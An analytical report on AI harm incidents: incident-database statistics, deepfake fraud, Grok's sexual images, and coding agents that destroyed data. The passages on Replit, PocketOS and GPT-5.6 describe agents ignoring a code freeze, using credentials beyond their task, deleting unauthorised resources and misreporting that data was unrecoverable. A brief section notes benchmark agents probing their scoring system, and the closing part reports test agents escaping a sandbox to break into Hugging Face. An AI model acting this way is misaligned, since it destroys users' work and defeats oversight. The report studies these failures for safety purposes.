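The researchers also recorded the layer at which each harm first arose. Harm at the capability layer comes from the system's own output or behaviour, for example a wrong answer. At the human interaction layer it comes from how people use or encounter the system, for example through deception. Systemic harm arises in labour markets, institutions or the environment. Their paper gives counts by layer only for incidents that they could match to companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, because they wanted to know whether companies had warned investors about such risks:

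| Layer | Matched incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1,107 | 58% |
| Human interaction | 472 | 25% |
| Systemic | 315 | 17% |

The finding that 58% of incidents come from a model's own behaviour applies only to this smaller set, which is limited to incidents involving a company that files with the commission. Many scams dropped out because nobody had named the organisation that supplied or used the system. As a result, the share of incidents classed as malicious use fell from 43% to 8%, while the share classed as system safety rose from 13% to 30%. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents. The set also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the set except Alphabet.

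### How many incidents involve framework hazards

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) provide the figures for the narrow reading in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They used a language model to assign the 869 incidents then in the AI Incident Database (AIID) to the MIT risk types. The model classified each incident three times, and they kept any category it assigned at least twice.

Two of the risk types correspond closely to hazards in the frameworks:

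- Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Malicious use made up just over 22% of incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation accounted for 15% and disinformation, surveillance and influence operations for 7%, which leaves about 1% or less for cyberattacks and weapons.
- AI that pursues its own goals. This type, the nearest to misalignment, made up less than 1%.

Together they come to about 2%. Harmful manipulation, which appears in Google's framework and the EU code, is harder to count. Including the whole 7% for disinformation, surveillance and influence operations brings the total to about 9%, which is too high because that category also covers surveillance and a single faked video of a politician. No risk type corresponds to faster AI research, which would cause harm through other hazards.

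These estimates are rough, since rounding alone could change them by a percentage point. The data also stop in January 2025, so they exclude the AI-assisted cyberattacks of 2026. In the tracker's more recent data, the vast majority of malicious incidents still fall under fraud, which the frameworks do not list as a separate hazard.

Rao and colleagues also compared the incidents with model cards, the documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of 461,181 cards collected in July 2024, only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained no real information. The remaining cards give an idea of which dangers developers think of:

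| Type of risk | Share of incidents | Share of risks mentioned in model cards |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 27% | 44% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 24% | 37% |
| Malicious use | 22% | 4% |
| Misinformation | 13% | 10% |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 4% | Under 2% |
| Overreliance and loss of autonomy | 2% | 0.6% |

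In model cards, developers wrote mostly about bias and technical failure, which account for about half of the incidents. They mentioned malicious use far less often than it occurred. Rao and colleagues suggest that such harm is hard to foresee because it depends on what other people decide to do. Since model cards list concerns rather than test results, this comparison covers the hazards developers named, not the ones they tested for.

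### How well coders agree

All these percentages depend on someone's reading of a news report. Neither Li and colleagues nor Hoffmann says how often independent coders agreed.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* describes a small check in which two people with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents and classified them separately. They rated the severity of each incident for ten types of harm. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.31 on severity, which is conventionally considered only "fair", and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU AI Act, which is considered "moderate".

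The two reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on final answers, which the team compared with those of eight language models. Four of the models did worse than chance on the EU risk level. After the team rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two reviewers on all five classifications.

That is a modest achievement, given how little people agreed about severity. The test used ten incidents, so one changed answer moves a simple percentage by ten points. The team also used the same incidents to improve the instructions, and plans to set aside others for a future test.

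Agreement scores are much higher in the study by Allmendinger and colleagues. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a tenth of the incidents, and its agreement with Opus 5.5 was 0.88 to 0.90 on risk type and 0.73 to 0.80 on the layer. Agreement between Opus 5.5 and a human coder was 0.92 on 100 incidents. The human comparison is more reassuring because two models from the same company could make the same mistakes.

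Part of the improvement probably comes from the written rules, which set out how coders should decide close calls and in what order. But this agreement only means the coders applied the rules consistently. A rule can still place an incident in a category that hides one of its causes.

### Why the studies disagree

AI failure was the most common mechanism in Hoffmann's sample, at 45%. Yet only 24% of Li's incidents involved a development failure, and 13% of Allmendinger's fell into the category of system safety, failures and limitations. Differences in method explain much of this gap.

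The studies cover different technologies. Hoffmann's sample includes older, single-purpose systems, which often harm people by making mistakes. Li and colleagues included only incidents involving generative AI, which is well suited to making fakes. They found that most harm was malicious and that most victims had not used the system themselves. They contrast these results with an earlier study by De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues, which classified 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and found the opposite on both points.

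The period a study covers also matters. The share of malicious use is 22% in Rao's data, which end in January 2025, and 43% in Allmendinger's, which run to September 2026. Deepfake fraud grew between those dates, consistent with the tracker's yearly figures. But the two studies used different databases, so we cannot attribute the whole increase to a real rise in malicious use.

Similar labels can cover different things. Hoffmann's "AI failure" includes errors, malfunctions and bias. In the MIT scheme, bias is classed as discrimination and an invented fact as misinformation, so neither counts towards Allmendinger's 13%. That figure therefore leaves out many incidents in which a model did something wrong.

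Counts of causes also depend heavily on whether coders can assign more than one to an incident. Li and Hoffmann could give an incident several causes, whereas Allmendinger's coders had to choose one risk type and one layer. Hoffmann, for example, presents the British visa case as a failure of human oversight. Under Allmendinger's rules, a wrong output that harms the person it concerns belongs to the capability layer, so the count would probably leave out the reviewers' part in the outcome.

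Deciding when an incident began can also take judgement. The MIT AI Incident Tracker places only 2% of incidents before deployment, while Li and colleagues traced 86 of their 499 incidents (17%) to how developers had collected or used data. The tracker covers more kinds of AI, which may explain some of the difference. But the people classifying incidents also have to decide, for example, whether a dispute over copied books began when the developer copied them or when the model went on sale.

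Finally, the number of events in an entry varies. Mengesha and colleagues observe that the OECD monitor sometimes records a broad story that combines several events, and that the AIID sometimes treats closely related events as one incident. Since most of Allmendinger's incidents appear only in the OECD monitor, the way it records events strongly affects the 43%.

### Studies that compare incidents with tests

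A brief search found no study that checks incidents one by one against the evaluations developers had run. Some research connects incidents and evaluations more loosely. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) develops an evaluation framework from incidents and expert guidance, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) treats evaluations of AI agents as a way to turn known types of failure into tasks that testers can run.

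The nearest match is a study of 1,331 incidents involving children. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, drew them from the same three databases, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. Two people coded each incident and chose the one failure most directly connected with the harm:

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organisation or governance | 779 | 59% |
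| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour or technical failure | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

Jiao and colleagues argue that a model can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm when a company offers it to children without suitable settings. The low share of incidents attributed to model failures supports this argument. However, they did not record which benchmarks the models had passed, so their title describes a possibility they did not measure.

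The coders' agreement on the type of failure was 0.67, which the researchers consider good enough only for tentative conclusions. Coders had particular trouble distinguishing breaches of social norms from breaches of regulation, and improper use from malicious use. In each pair, both categories are in the same row of the table, so the row totals are probably more reliable than the finer categories within them.

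A more serious problem is that model evaluations could catch some of the incidents classed as deployment failures. The largest category, with 398 incidents, covers systems that violated the norms of their setting. One example is Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, which discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues call this a deployment failure, but a tester who posed as a 13-year-old could have found it. OpenAI's tests for users under 18 have a similar purpose. Li and colleagues place a category with almost the same name among development failures.

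In another 146 incidents, users relied too heavily on a system, or its design made it seem misleadingly human. Jiao and colleagues note that a child can become dependent over weeks of conversation in which no single message breaks a rule. A test that scores one answer at a time would miss this. OpenAI's simulated long conversations are closer to this situation, but they do not recreate a relationship that lasts for months.

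Errors in the other direction are also possible. At a high school in the Baltimore area, an AI system mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The study counts the case as a technical failure, so it falls among the 15% that seem easiest to test for. An accuracy test could have measured the detector's false alarm rate, but it would not have covered the school's procedure, which did not require anyone to confirm an alert before armed officers responded.

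## Fraud and sexual images made with deepfake tools

A deepfake is an image, video or recording in which AI imitates a real person. Fraudsters use deepfakes to pose as someone the victim trusts, and other people make sexual deepfakes of women and children without consent. Developers' release tests cover only part of this harm, because they can't show whether a company will check a payment and nobody runs them on tools built for abuse. The sexual images that the chatbot Grok made around January 2026 are an exception, because a few simple prompts could have exposed the problem before launch.

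### Why deepfakes fill the record

Before 2023, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in the AIID. Since then, deepfake videos have accounted for more incidents than all three combined, according to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026). Reports of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022, while deepfakes have become much more convincing and easier to make.

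Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that some of the growth in all AI incidents comes from closer media attention. Journalists also tend to name the platform where a scam spread but not the tool that made it. The developer is therefore unknown in more than a third of the incidents since 2023, so nobody can look up which tests it ran.

Deepfake entries also vary widely in scale. The OECD incidents monitor's entry *Canadian Watchdog Finds X's Grok AI Tool Violated Privacy Laws* (2026) covers millions of sexual images. Another incident, in the data that Rao and colleagues used, is a single fake video that shows US congressman Rob Wittman endorsing military support for a Taiwanese party.

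### A fraud by video call

The best-known deepfake fraud took place in early 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company. Hong Kong police described the case that February, and Arup later confirmed that it was the victim. The fraud had four steps:

1. An employee received a message that appeared to come from Arup's chief financial officer in Britain. It asked for a confidential transaction, and the employee suspected a scam.
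2. The fraudsters invited the employee to a video call. The chief financial officer and several colleagues seemed to be on it, but all of them were deepfakes.
3. The call removed the employee's doubts. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, worth HK$200 million (about US$25 million) in total.
4. The employee later contacted head office and discovered the fraud.

The fraudsters used AI to fake the faces and voices. Inventing an urgent, secret deal and setting up bank accounts to receive the money are much older techniques, and the fraudsters did not need to break into Arup's computers.

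Arup has not published its payment rules in detail, but the sequence of events shows that no effective independent check took place before the money was sent. The employee looked for confirmation, and the video call seemed to provide it, but the fraudsters had arranged the call. If the employee had phoned the chief financial officer on a number already in the company's records, the fraud would probably have failed, however good the deepfakes were. A second approver who had not been on the call might also have stopped it.

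Fraud is not a category of its own in the three developers' frameworks or the EU code, so the hazard was not named in the sense used here. Developers test for it only in part, by checking whether their models comply with harmful requests, which can include requests for help with a scam, but public accounts of the Arup case do not identify the software behind the deepfakes. The tests in the system cards did not reproduce the incident, because they measure what a model writes or does, while this fraud depended on whether an employee believed a video and whether anyone else had to approve the payment.

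### Reported losses

The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its 2025 figures. Its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, records 22,364 of them. PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts the losses at more than $893 million. Most of that money went to investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

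| FBI figures for 2025 | All complaints | AI-related | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Total losses | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Losses to investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Losses to business email compromise | $3 billion | Over $30 million | About 1% |

Arup suffered business email compromise, a kind of fraud in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. PPC Land describes a typical version in which the criminal sends a fake email from an executive and then uses a cloned voice.

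The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams, which tend to involve large losses, account for 71% of AI-related losses but only 41% of all losses, so the higher average does not show that AI makes a given fraud more profitable.

The FBI warns that its AI figures may be too low. A victim who never learns that a voice was artificial has no reason to mention AI in a complaint. The Arup transfer alone was almost as large as the AI-related total for business email compromise in the United States in 2025, which suggests that one or two more large cases could change that total considerably. The figures may also include complaints that mention AI only because, for example, the fraudster was selling shares in an imaginary AI company. This was the first count, so it cannot show a trend.

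### Sexual images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), and is available through his social network X. In December 2025, xAI opened image generation and editing to all users, according to a lawsuit described in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). A user could give Grok a photo of a real person and ask it to undress them.

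The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. By one estimate, Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

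The first changes came in January, when Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok and xAI limited image generation and editing to paying users. On January 12, the UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's statement that it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. X also announced that it would block requests for such images in countries where they are illegal, according to *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, a summary by the law firm RPC.

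These restrictions did not stop all such images. Virginia's lawsuit alleges that users could still make them through Grok's separate app and website. A Reuters investigation, cited in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users told it the subjects had not consented. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website.

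The clearest official finding came from Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, who concluded on June 11 that X and xAI had broken the federal privacy law for private companies. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) states that xAI launched the tool without proper safeguards or enough thought about privacy. xAI had assessed the privacy effects of an earlier image model but did not assess this one until after launch, according to Pixel Envy's *No Privacy Impact Assessment Was Conducted of Grok Imagine Until After Launch*. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that Dufresne believed the companies were still breaking the law in June, although xAI had accepted some of his recommendations.

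Other cases remain open. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) had produced no decision by its October update, in which Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23. The European Commission has not finished its investigation.

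### What a test could have caught

The three frameworks and the EU code have no separate category for sexual images made without consent. On the broad reading, though, the hazard is easy to test. A tester can give the product a photo of a consenting adult, ask it in several ways to remove the clothes, and count the refusals. For images of children, a tester can check only whether the product refuses the written request.

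Reuters ran a test of this kind on the real product. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026) reports that Ofcom also planned one for February and March 2026, using its own accounts and devices. Such tests come close to reproducing the incident because the lack of refusals was its most important circumstance. But both came after the harm. The Canadian findings on privacy assessments do not settle whether xAI tested its image refusals before launch.

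A test would have helped only if the company had been willing to act on a bad result. Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that weak safeguards were part of the product's appeal. It cites a "spicy mode" for nudity and published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "girl" did not necessarily mean a child. SpaceXSI replies that it does not permit such images and adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. If Virginia is right, the main cause was an organisational failure, and a test would only have confirmed what managers already knew. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

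Many fake nude images come from tools that have no refusals to test. Some are "nudification" apps built to undress people in photos, so their developers' tests would measure how well they do this. Other people run open models on their own computers, as in the cases that Li and colleagues could trace. The original developer can test such a model and remove sexual images from its training data before publishing it, but anyone can then train the model further and remove its safeguards.

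An EU ban on nudification tools, which are built to make fake nude images of real people, took effect in the first week of December 2026. The UK government also planned a ban, but Burton's *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X* reports doubts about whether it would cover a general system such as Grok. Developers can test whether mainstream products refuse to make such images, and regulators can repeat the tests. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, a guide by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, advises companies to expect Ofcom to look for testing before deployment and for controls on both prompts and outputs.

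### What developers and researchers overlook

Rao and colleagues' study of model cards also compared incidents with academic work. Malicious use accounts for 17% of the 967 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which draws on 43 published frameworks. Its share of incidents is 22%, much closer to the repository's figure than to the 4% in the model cards. Rao and colleagues still conclude that both researchers and developers neglect fraud and manipulation. Social and environmental harms made up 18% of the repository's risks but 4% of incidents. Researchers' greater attention to these harms may be reasonable, since slow harms rarely produce a news story about a single event.

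When developers did mention a relevant risk, they often described it too vaguely to be useful. The card for one video model included a warning that it "outputs realistic faces". A tester could do little with that warning because it omits who might use the faces and for what. Rao and colleagues recommend that every listed risk include the situation in which harm might occur.

Part of the gap between model cards and incidents comes from the kinds of models involved. Language models made up 62% of those on Hugging Face, while deepfakes usually require models that produce images, video or voices. The researchers also counted a warning each time it appeared, even when many developers had copied the same sentence. Malicious use quadrupled as a share of the listed risks between 2022 and 2024, so newer cards might mention it more often.

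### Payment checks, platform rules and criminal law

One reply is that model tests are the wrong remedy, and that companies should instead verify payments, platforms should remove fake images, and the police should pursue the people who make them. These measures work whichever tool the offender used, including an open model that no developer controls.

The argument is strong for frauds like Arup's. Calling back to confirm a payment costs almost nothing and protects a company from human impersonators as well as deepfakes. But business email compromise accounts for only about 3% of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures. In an investment scam, the victim wants to make the payment, so a call back would not help. Removing scam advertisements might help more, but platforms have a financial reason to be slow about it. Reuters reported that Meta had projected that 10% of its revenue would come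 from advertisements for scams and banned goods, a figure that Meta called rough and too inclusive.

Platform rules also depend on what companies choose to examine. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She asks whether Europe needs new rules or better enforcement of existing ones. In the UK, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms in September that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images.

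X and xAI told Dufresne that users were responsible for the deepfakes and that criminal law could deal with them, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. At the time, Canada's bill to criminalise sexual deepfakes had not become law. Dufresne answered that criminal law alone responds only after significant harm has happened. For mainstream image tools, he has the better argument. Police can prosecute someone who shares a fake nude, but they cannot reliably remove every copy, whereas a tool that refuses the request never makes the image.

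## Agents that destroyed data without any attacker

AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using other software, have caused losses that nobody intended, unlike those from deepfake fraud. Several have deleted live databases or personal files during ordinary work. OpenAI and academic researchers now test for such errors, but their tests cover an agent's behaviour much better than the permissions and backups that determine how much damage an error does.

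### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, which sells online programming tools. He had imposed a "code and action freeze" to prevent any change to live systems. The agent ran commands anyway and deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

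When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had "panicked" and described a "catastrophic failure of judgment". It told him that the data could not be recovered. SFist (2025) reported that Lemkin accused the agent of inventing reports and user data to hide the damage.

That was wrong. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that also reverses database changes. Lemkin tried the rollback despite the agent's advice and got his data back, according to the software blogger Jack Vanlightly. The lasting harm was therefore smaller than the first reports suggested.

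Before Replit's agent deleted a live database, a Replit app used one database for testing and live customer data. Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate the two and restrict the agent to the test database by default, according to SaaStr. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described the separation as a beta feature that month. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the test database.

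### The PocketOS deletion

A similar case in April 2026 is unusually well documented because both the customer and the hosting company published accounts. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Jer Crane, describes what happened to his company, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. On April 24, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing.

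1. The agent found that some login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
2. It needed an access token, a key that lets a program send commands to a service, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it worked for everything in the Railway account.
3. The agent sent a single deletion command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

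The volume held the live database, and the backups appeared to have been lost with it. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps offsite copies for disasters and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. He disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token has full access, writing that narrower tokens existed but that Railway's own design made the broadest one the easiest to create.

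Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletion commands sent directly by software took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS, according to the Railway support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee confirmed that this kind of deletion had no grace period. Railway added one only after the PocketOS case, as its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced. Since Railway's own documentation had described the deletion as permanent, the data loss was partly an organisational failure.

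When Crane complained, Railway's chief executive replied, "We have evals for this." Railway continuously tests its own AI agent, which must ask the user to review destructive changes. But PocketOS was using Cursor's agent, which bypassed those protections by sending a command straight to Railway's servers.

### The agent's error and the size of the loss

| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
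|---|---|---|
| Agent's error | Changed a live system during a freeze | Guessed that the deletion would affect only the test system |
| Permissions | No approval needed for each command | A token for the whole account |
| Test and live systems | Shared one database | Separate, but the token worked on both |
| Backups | Rollback worked, though the agent denied it | Seemed lost, but Railway recovered the data |
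| Main change afterwards | Separate databases | 48 hours to undo a deletion |

Both agents made mistakes. PocketOS's project rules and Cursor's instructions prohibited destructive actions unless the user asked for them, and a more careful agent would have asked Crane first. But if the agent's token had worked only on the test system, the same wrong guess would not have damaged live data. If Railway had allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion, Crane could have reversed it himself.

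The excessive permissions were an integration failure, and the lack of an undo was an operational one. Testing Claude Opus 4.6 by itself could have measured how often the model guesses instead of checking, but such a test could not have found the token in PocketOS's files.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the causes of incidents into system factors, such as training and built-in instructions; contextual factors, such as the task and the available tools; and the agent's own errors of understanding or judgement. They argue that investigators need logs of what the agent read, reasoned and did. Public reports usually lack these logs, so researchers usually can't determine from them how much each cause mattered.

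The agents' apologies are a poor substitute for such logs, because a language model writes its explanation after the event, when asked, and the explanation may not match what caused the action. The Replit agent was also wrong about whether the data could be restored.

Dangerous permissions can exist for a long time without causing any loss. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off their agents' command-by-command approval because it slowed them down. Their computers held passwords for live databases. Two of the agents deleted tables from live systems, but the tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them. The company did not treat the deletions as security incidents, although nothing in the setup would have protected an important table.

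Approval steps have weaknesses too. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that a user can approve the exact text of a command without knowing which files it will delete. The paper also discusses OpenClaw, an agent that deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, even though she had told it to wait for her approval. By her account, the agent lost that instruction when it summarised a long conversation to save space.

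### How common such failures are in the record

*The Agent Incident Registry*, published in September 2026, catalogues 487 records of cases in which an AI agent acted, was attacked, produced something a person acted on, or failed a security test. It excludes deepfakes and disputes over training data.

Its compilers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security notices, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. They merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. Each record needed a source they could open and an exact quotation supporting it. They set aside another 52 leads that had no such source.

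The registry separates realised harm, such as the Replit deletion, from demonstrations. It classes EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, as a demonstration because no source documented harm to a customer.

| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Security flaw reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
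| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Failures with no attacker make up 19% of the records but 47% of those with realised harm. Of these recorded failures, 95% caused harm, but the rate among all such failures may differ because of what gets published. People rarely publish an account of an agent that nearly deleted something, whereas security researchers routinely publish flaws that nobody has exploited. The deletion of the temporary tables would probably have stayed private if the researchers had not used it as an example.

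The 92 failures also include many that are unlike the Replit case. The registry's breakdown implies that 44 involve autonomous machines that act in the physical world, such as robots. A generative AI agent took the action itself in only 38, and 34 of those caused actual harm. Besides deleting data, these agents did things such as publishing material that nobody had told them to publish.

### The comparison with InjecAgent

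The registry compares its records with InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark that tests agents against prompt injection. InjecAgent pairs each of 17 ordinary tools with each of 62 attacks, which makes 1,054 cases.

They then matched each tool to the real products it most resembled, using the registry's twelve kinds of deployment. Workplace assistants and web-browsing agents accounted for 434 cases each, and coding agents for 186. The other nine kinds, which include consumer chatbots and multi-agent systems, had none. All 1,054 cases begin with an attacker, so an agent could pass every one and still delete a database because it guessed wrong.

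This shows a gap in InjecAgent, but it is weak evidence about safety testing in general. InjecAgent was designed to study prompt injection, so its omission of other failures is unsurprising. The registry presents the comparison as a worked example and does not repeat it for other benchmarks. The figure of three out of twelve also depends on how tools were matched to products. A literal reading would have put every case under a single heading, "agent framework".

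The records have limits too:

- Selection. The registry contains what people chose to disclose. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative agent acted. Successful safeguards seldom make the news.
- Labelling. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second checked all 487 records with those labels in view. The authors therefore report no measure of agreement between independent coders.
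- Commercial interest. The authors' employer sells security products for AI agents, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, which counts 188 cases of damage without an attacker, also comes from a security company.

None of this undermines the registry's basic point that tests that only simulate attacks miss a kind of failure that has caused real losses. To cover it, the authors recommend tests that contain no hostile text and instead vary the agent's workload, the state of the system, the permissions and the means of recovery.

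### Tests that need no attacker

Such tests already exist. By February 2026, OpenAI had included a section on destructive actions in the system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and warned there that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can hide a dangerous command. Several academic benchmarks from the second half of 2026 test similar situations.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) introduces *UnderSpecBench*, a benchmark that gives coding agents harmless but incomplete instructions for maintaining software systems. It measures whether they act on the wrong target or do more than the user intended, and such violations occurred consistently across agents and models. The PocketOS agent made a similar error when it guessed what a deletion would affect.

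*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) also uses requests that an ordinary user might make. It allows "Prepare the directory for a clean run" because the user's goal is harmless, even though an unsafe agent might read the request too broadly. It excludes an explicit order to delete every file, since the user would then have asked for the harm. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) includes a category for destructive operations and distinguishes between an agent that deletes its own temporary files and one that destroys the user's existing work.

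*InfraBench* (2026) is closer to the conditions of a live service, because agents have to repair databases and servers. It flagged 27 risky actions in logs from 515 runs. Most were attempts to probe the test's scoring system, but three were destructive. These included deleting live data on one server in a database cluster and wiping a server to make it rejoin the others after a network fault. The benchmark also checks whether the data survived, which can reveal a loss even if nobody spots the command that caused it.

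These benchmarks fill much of the gap in InjecAgent that the registry revealed. They test how an agent handles vague instructions and data it should preserve. But their results apply only to the permissions and backups the researchers chose, and a customer's system may differ. For example, the customer may have left an access token with broad permissions in an old file.

### A tested hazard that still caused losses

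OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol for accidental deletion. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026) describes a test in which the model has to complete a task without overwriting the user's changes and data. Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below the 0.88 of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Both scored 0.44 on a stricter measure that also required the model to complete the task correctly.

OpenAI also replayed its staff's coding sessions, as it later did for Astra, and looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored Sol's actual use inside the company.

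In one internal case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them, so it chose numbers 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped their programs and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. OpenAI advised users to supervise the model, particularly during long coding tasks.

By July 16, a week after the date on the card, OpenAI had investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. One came from the AI investor Matt Shumer. According to *Incident 1671* in the AI Incident Database, an agent helping with a clean-up got the location of his home folder wrong and began to delete everything in it. It had removed most of his files by the time Shumer stopped it.

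Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on OpenAI's coding tool Codex, explained how the model deleted users' home folders by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model typically tried to redefine "$HOME", the setting that holds the location of a user's home folder, to point to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access to their computers and turned off both the sandbox, which limits the files an agent can reach, and the automatic review of risky actions.

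OpenAI had therefore named and tested the hazard, and had seen it happen to its own staff. The published tests did not reproduce the mistake with the home folder, but they were fair warning of the general problem. Serious errors were rare, but the model was used so widely that some users still lost files.

OpenAI had also changed its safeguards shortly before the deletions. It had tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, but for GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead. Whether the older instructions would have prevented the deletions is unknown. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) reported that the company afterwards promised to update the instructions that Codex gives the model, steer users towards safer settings and add protections to the software around the model. In August, OpenAI changed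 Codex to check the target of every deletion command before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026).

In realistic browsing and workplace settings, OpenAI found that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. But deployers still decide what an agent can access. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season after someone gave it access to the production server.

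## The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share models and datasets. As with the deleted databases, no human attacker was involved. But this time the hazard was on the developers' lists of severe dangers, which include large cyberattacks, and the harm happened while OpenAI was testing for that hazard.

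The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the tasks in a sandbox that it had tried to cut off from the internet. It also turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

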